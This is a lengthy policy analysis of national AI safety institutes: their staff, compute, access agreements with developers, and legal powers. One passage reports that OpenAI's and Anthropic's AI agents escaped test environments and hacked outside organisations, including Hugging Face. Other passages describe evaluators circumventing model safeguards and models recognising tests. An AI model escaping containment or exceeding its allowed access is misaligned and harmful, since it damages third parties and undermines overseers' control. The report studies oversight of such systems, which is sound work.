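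BSI is good evidence for this argument. It has had an office on the campus of Saarland University since 2021, and by November 2025 the office had about 30 staff and two AI units, according to Kühn (2025), in *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*. One unit works on the security of AI systems, and the other on methods for assessing them and on consumer protection. Thirty is about as many people as the American centre had in 2024 or the Japanese institute has now, but a count of staff by institute would still give Germany a zero.

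The comparison is limited because the 30 people are the whole office and their subject overlaps only partly with that of an AI safety institute. BSI's *Artificial Intelligence* page describes basic research, test criteria and test methods for AI in uses such as image recognition and self-driving cars. Knowing how to fool an image classifier helps in getting around a chatbot's safeguards. Testing whether a model can break into a company's network takes other skills, which a cybersecurity office probably has elsewhere in the organisation. Testing whether it can help someone make a biological weapon takes skills that neither BSI nor BNetzA is known for. BSI's expertise also didn't get the German government access to Mythos when it first needed to know what the model could do.

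A host agency's size can be misleading. BNetzA had the equivalent of 3,033 full-time staff on 1 January 2026, but nearly all of them have nothing to do with frontier models. The bill that gave it duties under the EU's AI Act, published by the Bundestag, put the extra staff cost at €3.678 million a year. At €90,000 per person, that would pay for about 40 people. Their task is to enforce the Act, so it would be a mistake to count them as testers, as it would be with the EU AI Office's enforcement staff.

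BNetzA's enforcement role may even reduce what the institute can learn. The agency became Germany's market surveillance authority for AI on 29 July 2026, a month before the institute's formal launch (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Pralle and colleagues warn that a developer might hesitate to share confidential information with the institute if BNetzA could then use it to ask the European Commission to act against the developer. They suggest that the institute give BSI and BNetzA only general findings that don't identify a developer, which is hard to do while those two agencies make up the institute. The government has said that the institute is not a regulator, but a developer's lawyers will also consider who employs the people they deal with there.

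LNE, by contrast, specializes in metrology, the science of measurement. A national metrology laboratory exists to make sure that two people who measure the same thing get the same answer, within a known margin of error. AI testing badly needs this consistency, because small changes in a prompt, or in the tools a model may use, can change its score. Two institutes can therefore test the same model and get different results for reasons unrelated to the model. The Network put "measurement" in its new name, and LNE has more experience with measurement than most AI safety institutes are likely to acquire.

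A metrologist can say whether a test of hacking ability gives stable results, but needs a hacker to decide what to look for and design the test. In INESIA, the hacker would come from ANSSI and the specialist in how models work would come from Inria, which is an argument for a federation. Outsiders have little evidence of whether the three actually work on the same tests.

Germany and France are not starting from nothing, since existing agencies host their institutes. But this doesn't show that founding the institutes changed anything, because BSI's office and LNE's laboratory were there before and would still be there if the institutes closed. Showing a change would require a test or an assessment that the agencies could not have produced separately.

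### What the evidence favours

The evidence suggests that Germany is at an early stage of building its institute and that the coordinator is a temporary arrangement. A government that mainly wanted to impress foreigners would probably have acted sooner. Germany signed the Seoul statement in May 2024, when announcing an institute would have drawn the most praise, but took two more years to found one. dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) reports that the institute began work "ohne Fototermin und großen Bahnhof" (without a photo call or fanfare). The Mythos episode also gave the government a practical reason to want a body that developers and foreign institutes would deal with.

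The October answer to parliament is the main evidence against this reading. A government that is building something usually has at least a vague plan for its staff and money. But October was less than five months after the decision, and the predictions can only be checked between June 2028 and June 2029. If the 2028 federal budget has no line for the institute and nobody has advertised a technical post, "early stage" will no longer describe it well. The institute might still be a coordinator, and BSI's publications would be the place to check whether it is.

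France fits the coordinator reading best. It has older bodies with relevant skills and a host whose job is coordination, and its paper for the Network, on limited resources, suits that role. The timing also gives some support to the outside-audience reading, since France announced INESIA just before it hosted the Paris summit of February 2025. But the summit better explains when France announced the institute than why it created it, because Inria and LNE had begun working together on evaluation months earlier. The paper could also be the start of a speciality, but one paper is too little evidence to tell.

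India is harder to classify. Its announcement came in the same weeks, and India co-chaired the Paris summit. Because the grants came first, a sceptic can say that the ministry put a fashionable name on an existing programme, and a defender can say that it gave a scattered programme a centre. Both descriptions fit what is known. Neither the early-stage nor the specialist reading has much support yet, though the specialist reading would be more plausible if the universities produced something other institutes adopted, such as tests in Indian languages. The two-year mark is January 2027, so outputs over the next year or so should be informative.

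None of the four readings fits Kenya, because they all assume that an institute exists. Kenya accepted a seat in a network that was open to government offices, and it isn't known to have claimed anything more. Calling its institute symbolic would blame the Kenyan government for a label that others applied. The seat may still be useful to Kenya if other members share their tools. An advertised technical post or a line in the national budget would be the first sign that Kenya is setting up an institute.

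## Do the institutes have the computing power and model access that testing needs?

Britain's AI Security Institute is the only body on the list with a well-documented guarantee of time on national AI computers. The British and American bodies have the best-documented access to models before release. Japan, South Korea and Australia have signed agreements with developers, but the known terms cover discussion and joint work and do not guarantee access to unreleased models.

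### Why testing takes so much

A single attempt at a task, such as breaking into a simulated company network, can take little computing power, but evaluators repeat each task many times because a model that fails once may succeed on the next try. Rare successes matter because an attacker can also keep trying. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a model that succeeds one time in 20, a single attempt will miss the ability 95 per cent of the time, and evaluators need 59 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

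Long tasks take more computing power per attempt. A model working as an agent may take hundreds of steps, and it needs tools such as a command line, a browser and a set of machines to attack. The evaluator has to run and reset these for each attempt. Evaluators also vary the instructions, tools and time allowed to draw out the model's full ability. If they do this badly, the model looks safer than it is. Fifty tasks with 20 attempts each under five set-ups come to 5,000 runs. Repeating those runs on a version with weaker safeguards brings the total to 10,000.

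The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and runs the model on its own machines, so an institute testing it needs a generous usage allowance, plus computers to run the simulated networks and grade the results. To test an open-weight model, the institute has to supply all the computing itself.

With an ordinary customer account, an evaluator can do much of this work, including repeating tasks, connecting tools and trying to get around the safeguards with prompts. But customers can't test a model before its release, and the version they get is built to refuse the most dangerous requests. A refusal is evidence that the safeguards worked that time, but the evaluator still doesn't know what the model could have done without them. The developer can also cap usage, suspend an account that keeps asking about weapons, or change the model halfway through a test.

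### From a customer account to the weights

The public interface gives an institute the least access to a model. An institute has to rely on it when a developer doesn't give it access before launch. The British institute was probably in this position in September 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic launched new models, reportedly without sharing them with it first.

An early interface works in much the same way, but evaluators can use it before the release, while the developer still has time to fix any problems they find. In a May 2026 NIST announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the American centre reported evaluating some state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased.

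A version of a model with reduced safeguards lets evaluators test for abilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. According to NIST, developers "frequently" give the American centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. Without such a version, evaluators have to break the safeguards themselves, and if they fail, they can't tell whether the model lacks a harmful ability or the safeguards are blocking it.

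A deeper level of access includes internal information. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a customer may see only a summary. Testers can use the full text to see whether a model identified a prompt as a possible test, and company documents to learn how its developer trained it. The nearest documented example of such access is at Britain's AI Security Institute, which describes having "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, though it is unclear whether this includes unedited reasoning.

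An evaluator who has a model's weights can retrain the model to stop it refusing requests, study its internal activity and run it without the developer watching. The American centre has assessed several models this way, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, but all were open-weight models that anyone could download. There is no well-documented case of a developer giving an institute the weights of a closed frontier model. Developers have a reason to refuse, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* describes a research programme on protecting weights from theft, in which the British institute takes part.

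Open weights give an institute deeper access to a model, but it usually gets them only when the public does, and without the company's internal documents. The institute's evaluators may learn more about how the model behaves than they could from early access through an interface, but less about how the developer made it.

### Reserved computing and national machines

When the British government founded its institute, it acknowledged that testing would depend on both model access and computing power. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), it promised the institute priority use of the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers built for AI. The government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) went further and gave the institute its own guaranteed access track. Most other users apply for time project by project, but the institute decides how to use its capacity, which matters when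 a developer offers a model at short notice.

No figure for the institute's share of national compute is firmly established. Its website advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of compute, but that is the value of national machines and programmes that others also use. This value is more than 20 times the institute's yearly budget, and adding the two together would be a mistake.

Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer, had about 5,448 Nvidia chips, and that Dawn, in Cambridge, had about 1,024 from Intel. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* page now lists another Cambridge machine, Zenith, in place of Dawn. If the UK institute had a 5 per cent share of Isambard-AI, it would have about 270 chips. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, they would cost about $7 million a year, which is the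 Canadian institute's entire budget. The share and the rent are illustrative, but they suggest that budgets alone understate Britain's lead, because separate funds pay for the national machines.

The government plans to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030, from 21 to 420 AI exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second). The institute's capacity will grow at the same rate only if its share of the resource stays the same.

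For the other institutes, no reserved computing is firmly established, and the most one can list is machines they might be able to use:

- **United States.** Transformer reports that the Department of Energy has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The centre's mandate, as NIST describes it, includes working with that department on evaluations, but this gives it no fixed claim on the department's machines.
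- **European Union.** EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership, serves researchers and companies across its member countries. A share for the AI Office is not established.
- **Canada.** The British roadmap credits Canada with a multibillion-dollar commitment to public computing, which is a national figure and not the institute's.
- **Japan.** The large one-off grant to Japan's institute covers preparatory work on a dedicated test facility, so any computing there lies in the future.
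- **South Korea, Singapore and India.** Neither a reserved share nor a right to use particular national machines is firmly established.

A national supercomputer may be of little use to an institute that has to queue for it. If a developer gives the institute access to a model for ten days before release and the next free slot is a month away, the institute can't use the supercomputer to test the model in time. Developers may also object to running sensitive tests on a machine they consider insecure.

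### What the developers have agreed to

British access to AI models began as a political pledge. In 2023 the prime minister announced that leading AI companies would give the taskforce that became the institute priority access to their models. The institute's founding paper said only that the government would seek the same for the institute. A government statement to Parliament, in Westminster Brief's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, mentions a later memorandum with Anthropic. The AI Security Institute has also announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

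The American agreements come closest to promising access. The first two date from August 2024, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for receiving major new models. The centre announced three more on 5 May 2026 and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's instructions. The new agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies may take part.

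Less than a week later, the Commerce Department had taken the announcement down. According to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), the link led to an error message on 11 May and later to the centre's own site. The department gave no explanation. Transformer reported in July that the centre was still testing frontier models, but the removal makes the agreed terms harder for outsiders to check. The White House's voluntary testing framework is also hard to check, because officials finalised it in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that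 had sued for them.

The agreements in Asia and Australia are newer. Japan's institute summarised its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) and *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026). South Korea's science ministry signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic after the minister met the company's chief executive in February 2026. DigitalToday's *Science ministry, Anthropic sign MOU on global AI safety and security* adds that the ministry already had cooperation arrangements with Nvidia, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Australian Government (2026) published the full text of its memorandum with Anthropic.

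| Signatory | Date | Developer | What the developer promises or agrees to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 2023 | "Leading AI tech companies" | Priority access for the taskforce | UK government |
| UK government | By July 2025 | Anthropic | Terms not established | Westminster Brief |
| UK institute | — | Google DeepMind | Wider research collaboration | AI Security Institute |
| US institute | August 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI (separately) | A framework for access to major new models | NIST |
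| US centre | May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Evaluation before and after release; joint research | NIST |
| Japan's institute | 29 October 2025 | Anthropic | Exchange of information and good practice on evaluation methods | Japan AI Safety Institute |
| Japan's institute | 29 May 2026 | OpenAI | Exchange of views on evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity | Japan AI Safety Institute |
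| Australian government | 1 April 2026 | Anthropic | Technical exchanges and collaboration, including with the institute | Australian Government |
| South Korean science ministry | 2026 | Anthropic | Cooperation on evaluating models and agents, and on finding security weaknesses | DigitalToday |

The table is probably incomplete. For example, Australia's AI Safety Institute refers to "memorandums" with "frontier AI labs", which suggests it has more than one agreement. There is no firm evidence that Canada, Singapore, India or the EU AI Office has an agreement with a developer. The EU has less need of one because it can rely on the AI Act.

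### What a memorandum commits a company to

Australia's memorandum is the easiest to judge because the whole text is public. It is a statement of intent, "not intended to have legal effect", and doesn't commit either side to any future arrangement. One item covers technical exchanges with safety institutions, while most of the rest concerns productivity, energy, data centres, start-ups and skills. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) called work with the Australian institute "central" to the memorandum and said it would share findings with the institute. The company may well intend to do this, but the signed text would allow it to do much less.

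A commitment that testers could rely on would specify which models it covers, how many days before release the institute gets them, whether it gets versions without safeguards, how much it may use them, and what it may publish. The Australian text specifies none of this, and neither do the Japanese summaries. The South Korean agreement goes further by listing evaluations of models and agents as a shared task, but an institute could do those evaluations on models already on sale.

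A memorandum can still be useful because it gives each side a known contact and can settle confidentiality before a model needs urgent discussion. It also makes a refusal more embarrassing for the company. A young institute can sensibly start with exchanges about methods, especially if it lacks the staff to test an unreleased model well.

A government may stop even a willing developer from sharing its models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a report that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" and described it as standing policy. By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing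 of AI models* (2026). The best-funded institute in the world had apparently lost early access to two leading developers' models, though only briefly, at the request of a foreign government.

### Does dependence soften criticism?

An institute that depends on developers for voluntary access to their models has a reason to go easy on them. A developer loses little by withdrawing access, but the institute would lose much of what justifies its budget. Its staff might therefore avoid an awkward test, delay a report or soften its wording, perhaps without noticing. Outsiders would struggle to detect this because they rarely learn which tests an institute chose not to run.

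The host government may add to the pressure, because a minister who wants a company's investment has little reason to welcome a damning report on its model. Australia's memorandum covers both safety work and investment in data centres, and the British roadmap presents a partnership with Anthropic as a way to gain a national "stake" in frontier AI.

In June 2026 a British minister told Parliament that developers respect the institute and added, "That is why it has early access". The remark is consistent with respect for either the institute's skill or its discretion. Depending on developers for access does some good if they value skill, because the institute has to stay competent to keep its access, but the worry about dependence is justified if they value discretion.

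Some evidence suggests that the British institute does not soften its findings. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities that the institute had discovered. But developers benefit from hearing about flaws they can fix before release. Finding that a developer should not release a model would be a harder test of the institute's independence, and the institute was set up to avoid giving that verdict. Its founding paper rules out declaring any system "safe" and gives it no responsibility for release decisions.

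Open-weight models partly solve the access problem, because an institute can test them without anyone's permission and publish whatever its own government allows. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An institute with no access agreements could therefore learn roughly what the leading closed models of several months earlier could do, at least in hacking.

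Several months is a long delay for a warning, though, and tests of an open-weight model don't show how well a closed model's safeguards work. The open-weight models that NIST lists among the American centre's recent assessments (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3) are also all Chinese, so the centre can criticise Chinese developers most freely but still needs the cooperation of the American companies closest to the frontier.

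Comparing an institute's reports on models whose developers granted it access with its reports on other models would help to show whether it softens its findings in return for access. Milder descriptions of similar weaknesses in the first group would be good evidence that it does. The British institute would be the better one to study, because the American centre's mandate treats some foreign models as those of "adversaries", which could by itself explain a harsher tone.

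Small institutes have the most to gain from testing open-weight models because they have the least access to other models, but they are also the least able to afford the testing. Although GLM-5.2 costs almost nothing to download, running it through thousands of long tasks takes enough hardware that an institute with a budget like Canada's or Australia's would have to weigh the cost against salaries.

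## What does the law let each institute do, and what protects it?

The EU AI Office is the only body on the list that can itself compel a developer to hand over a model or information about it. A statute provides for South Korea's institute but gives it no such power. The British and American institutes have the best access to unreleased models, but they have neither a statutory basis nor the power to compel developers, so the government can rename them, move them or replace their leaders without a vote.

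An institute's legal position depends on three things, and a country can have any one of them without the others. The first is a statute that creates or names the institute, which makes it harder to abolish. The second is a power to compel developers to hand over models and information they would rather keep. The third is a power to act on findings, which often belongs to another part of government and determines whether a bad test result has consequences.

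The table gives the position in early December 2026. "None known" means that no such statute or power is firmly established.

| Institute | Does a statute create or name it? | Can it compel a developer? | Who can act on its findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | No | No | Ministers, regulators and security agencies, if they choose |
| US | No, but a House bill would | No | The Commerce Department, through export controls, and other agencies, if they choose |
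| EU AI Office | Yes, the AI Act names it | Yes, since 2 August 2026 | The European Commission, which can restrict or recall a model and fine its developer |
| Japan | No | No | Ministries, mainly through guidance and advice |
| South Korea | Yes, Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | No, but the science ministry can demand material when it suspects a breach | The science ministry, through orders and small fines |
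| Singapore | None known | None known | Existing regulators, under their own laws |
| Canada | None known | None known | Existing regulators, under their own laws |
| Australia | None known | No, it advises | Existing regulators, under their own laws |

### What the EU AI Office can demand

The European Commission set up the AI Office by its own decision in early 2024. The AI Act, which became law that August, names the Office and makes the Commission responsible for enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. The Office does this on the Commission's behalf. Developers have had duties under those rules since August 2025, but for the first year the Office could only work with developers informally. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to compel them to comply, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

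The powers get stronger in steps:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer.
2. If the answers don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts. The Commission can demand access for them through an interface or other technical means, including the source code.
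3. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk, and can make it restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The fixed sum sets the maximum fine only for developers with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. A developer also risks a fine just for refusing an information request, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during an investigation, according to Fortune (2026). The powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters.

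In the spring of 2026 the Commission wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos model but had no means of insisting, because the AI Office's powers had not yet begun. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told reporters that it would "ensure to receive" access, if needed, once those powers began in August, IAPP reported. Anthropic did offer access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe. It is not known whether the Commission has since demanded the model for the AI Office.

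### Has the Office used its powers?

So far the Office is known to have taken only the first step. By 26 August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) describes this as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. The Commission did not name the recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices*, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said it had left out some developers because it had already held close talks with them.

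The AI Office faced a harder test after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's agent breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's breached three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). An institute without legal powers could only have accepted the voluntary documents or tried to persuade the companies to provide more.

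The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December. Its spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information", and Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. There is no known compulsory evaluation, market restriction or fine. Four months is a short time for a regulator building its first case, so the lack of enforcement is weak evidence that the Commission is timid.

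The Act itself may be the bigger obstacle. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so legal experts doubt that the Act covers them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption doesn't extend to "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, which doesn't clearly cover an agent that escapes from a simulation.

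The British and American institutes do their most valuable work before release, when they see some models because developers agree to show them. The EU, which has the strongest law on the list, can insist on seeing a model, but its clearest right to do so begins when the developer puts the model on the European market. If the sceptical lawyers are right, the EU's law is weakest before release.

Models on the market before 2 August 2025 also have longer to comply, as Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes in advice to companies. This probably matters little for leading models, because developers replace them often.

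### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Under Article 12, the science minister "may operate" an AI safety research institute to protect people's lives, health and property from the risks of AI. The article gives the institute a legal identity and a list of tasks, including research on risks and ways to evaluate safety. But it permits rather than requires the minister to run an institute, and it doesn't guarantee a budget or staffing level.

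The Act gives its coercive powers to the ministry. Developers of systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power must identify and reduce risks. Under Article 40, the ministry can demand material from a company or inspect its premises when it suspects a breach, and can then order the company to stop or correct the breach. The highest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. For a large developer, the order and the bad publicity would matter far more than the fine. The institute's findings could support a case, but it is a research body and its staff are not inspectors.

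Japan passed its AI law, Act No. 53 of 2025, mainly to promote AI. Article 16 provides for the government to carry out "research and studies", including on cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and to guide and advise businesses based on the results. The law asks businesses to cooperate but sets no penalties for those that refuse. It doesn't create or name the AI Safety Institute.

The institute gets its role from government plans made under the same law. In *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), the Cabinet Office describes it as "responsible for the technical evaluation of AI models" and promises to "fundamentally strengthen" it. The plan also promises a mechanism to connect the institute's evaluation results to ministries' rules, guidelines and operations. That would give its findings an official audience, which many institutes lack, but the ministries would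 still decide what to do with them.

A plan is easier to change than a statute. The cabinet adopted its first AI plan on 23 December 2025, and the second is dated 14 July 2026, less than seven months later. That revision favoured the institute, but a less interested cabinet could use the next one to cut the institute back. The government also said it would keep the AI law itself under review.

### Leaders who want compulsory testing

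No known statute creates the Canadian, Australian or Singaporean institutes or lets them demand access to a model. Canada came closest to a general AI law with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but the bill lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended.

The leaders of Canada, Australia and Singapore have since called for more than their own institutes can do. On 22 September 2026 they joined a statement by leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission that asked for mandatory testing before release and for outside experts to have enough access to judge the risks. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). So the two governments whose institutes have the best-documented early access did not back a call to make such access compulsory. They may have feared upsetting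 arrangements that already work for them, but their motive is not established. A domestic law giving the institute a right of access would be a clearer sign of commitment from Canada, Australia or Singapore than signing the statement.

### An American centre with experts and no statute

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the institute survived. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that governments had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*.

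The name change had less effect than this language suggested. NIST (2025) told its advisers that the centre remained inside NIST, and the centre continued to test models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that the centre went on to publish an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, although people had expected a turn from AI safety to accelerating AI.

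The political trouble became serious in April 2026, when the department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre and the White House removed him four days into the job. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him, then resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director. The centre had no legally protected post or term of office because it had no statute, though the lack of a statute did not cause these departures.

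On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave other agencies much of the work that the centre might have expected to lead. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". The other agencies must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, on the overall design, but the order doesn't mention the centre.

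The order also provides for a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government a covered model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order therefore gives the government a more formal way to receive models without giving any agency the power to require developers to hand them over.

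### The halt to publishing

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while they carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the Journal's story, which named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The directive came amid worry that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials objected that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

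An institute can publish its overall findings and withhold the dangerous details, as the British one does. Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker, and some tests use classified information.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepted that the NSA had an important role and asked for the centre to work alongside it. He argued that public findings help outside researchers, and that the centre had helped American businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. He asked the administration to let the centre publish "to the extent possible".

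The centre published again after the halt, though later accounts tend to treat the halt as total. According to NIST (2026), it released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, three weeks after Budd's letter. NIST's list of the centre's output also includes an assessment of the later Chinese model GLM-5.3, a joint exercise with the British institute, guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, which is open for comment until February 2027.

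The restriction therefore seems to apply mainly to the centre's reviews of leading American models, which are the most useful ones for checking American developers' safety claims. Budd's best examples of useful publication concerned Chinese models, where the administration had the least reason to object, so it may already have been willing to allow what his letter asked for.

### Closer to the president

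In the autumn the centre took its third name, CAISSI. According to its NIST page, it leads unclassified evaluations, which fits how the order divides the work. The bigger change is in who directs its officials. An October report, relayed by Reuters, described a plan to move three of them to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to the same report, Lutnick had invited the two men about six months earlier to manage the centre jointly with him. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI.

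Critics told the Associated Press they worried that political staff could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. ABC News reported that others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money.

Good evidence supports the argument for prominence. Earlier in 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer found that the centre played only a peripheral part in these decisions. The centre appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, but the tests seem to have had little effect on the outcome. The Commerce Department, which formally made the decision on Mythos and Fable, had both the test results and the legal power to act, but no rule required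 it to consider the results when using that power. Without such a rule, influence depends on access to the people who decide, and more of them are in the White House than at NIST.

The same arrangement makes the critics' fear more credible. Cairncross, reportedly one of the officials who stopped the reports, would become one of the centre's supervisors. The centre could also easily lose the president's support, as Burns did in four days. The White House can ask for a bigger budget, but the centre's regular $10 million comes from Congress, which would have to vote for any lasting increase.

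### The bills in Congress

The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, is the bill with the best-documented progress. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with members of both parties on 18 June 2026 (official record, U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026), and the House science committee approved it unanimously a week later. The bill would establish the centre in law by amending a 2020 statute on AI research.

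The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is twice the centre's regular funding but a quarter of the British institute's yearly budget. An authorisation only permits spending up to a certain level. Congress must appropriate the money in a separate law, so the centre could gain a statute and still receive its regular $10 million.

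Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money but didn't want the argument to endanger the bill. Transformer cites a House rule that prevented members from going above $20 million. Both explanations suggest that the figure reflects what could get through the committee rather than an estimate of what testing costs.

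H.R. 9363 would largely let the centre continue its current work, with more stability. It would also require a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and give it more authority. Transformer found that some legislators had discussed moving it to another department, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting business can conflict with safety.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already published a more ambitious draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would give the centre $100 million a year and block state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The centre would also license outside auditors, and large developers would have to hire them but not follow their recommendations, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Most Democrats found the block on state laws too broad, and Transformer judged in July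 that this left the draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. In the Senate, Todd Young and Maria Cantwell have reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would also write the centre into law, according to Briefly's *Tech bills of the week*.

The committee vote in June is the most recent firmly dated step for any of these proposals. There is no firm evidence that either chamber had held a floor vote on one by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

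### Has Britain moved towards a statute?

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, said that legislation would make developers' voluntary testing commitments binding and give Britain's institute more independence from ministers. No such law followed, and in 2026 the government moved the institute to the Cabinet Office by announcement, as it can with any team inside a department.

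Pressure for regulation has grown since. In October, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as treading "a delicate path" between its relations abroad and louder calls for rules at home. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. Since October, the government has promised the institute more money, but there is no firm evidence of a bill to establish it in law or give it power over developers.

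### Does a statute make an institute real?

Britain's institute has more influence over its own government than the American one does, though neither has a statute or the power to compel developers. Transformer credits the British institute with feeding into regulation and working with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Since neither institute has a statute, money and political support explain the difference better than the law does. The comparison counts against the view, sometimes held by supporters of legislation, that an institute becomes a proper part of the state when it gets a statute.

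A mandate also doesn't guarantee capacity. In 2026 only 40 of the EU AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Article 12 gives South Korea's institute a firmer legal identity than Britain's has, but it can't provide people who know how to test a frontier model.

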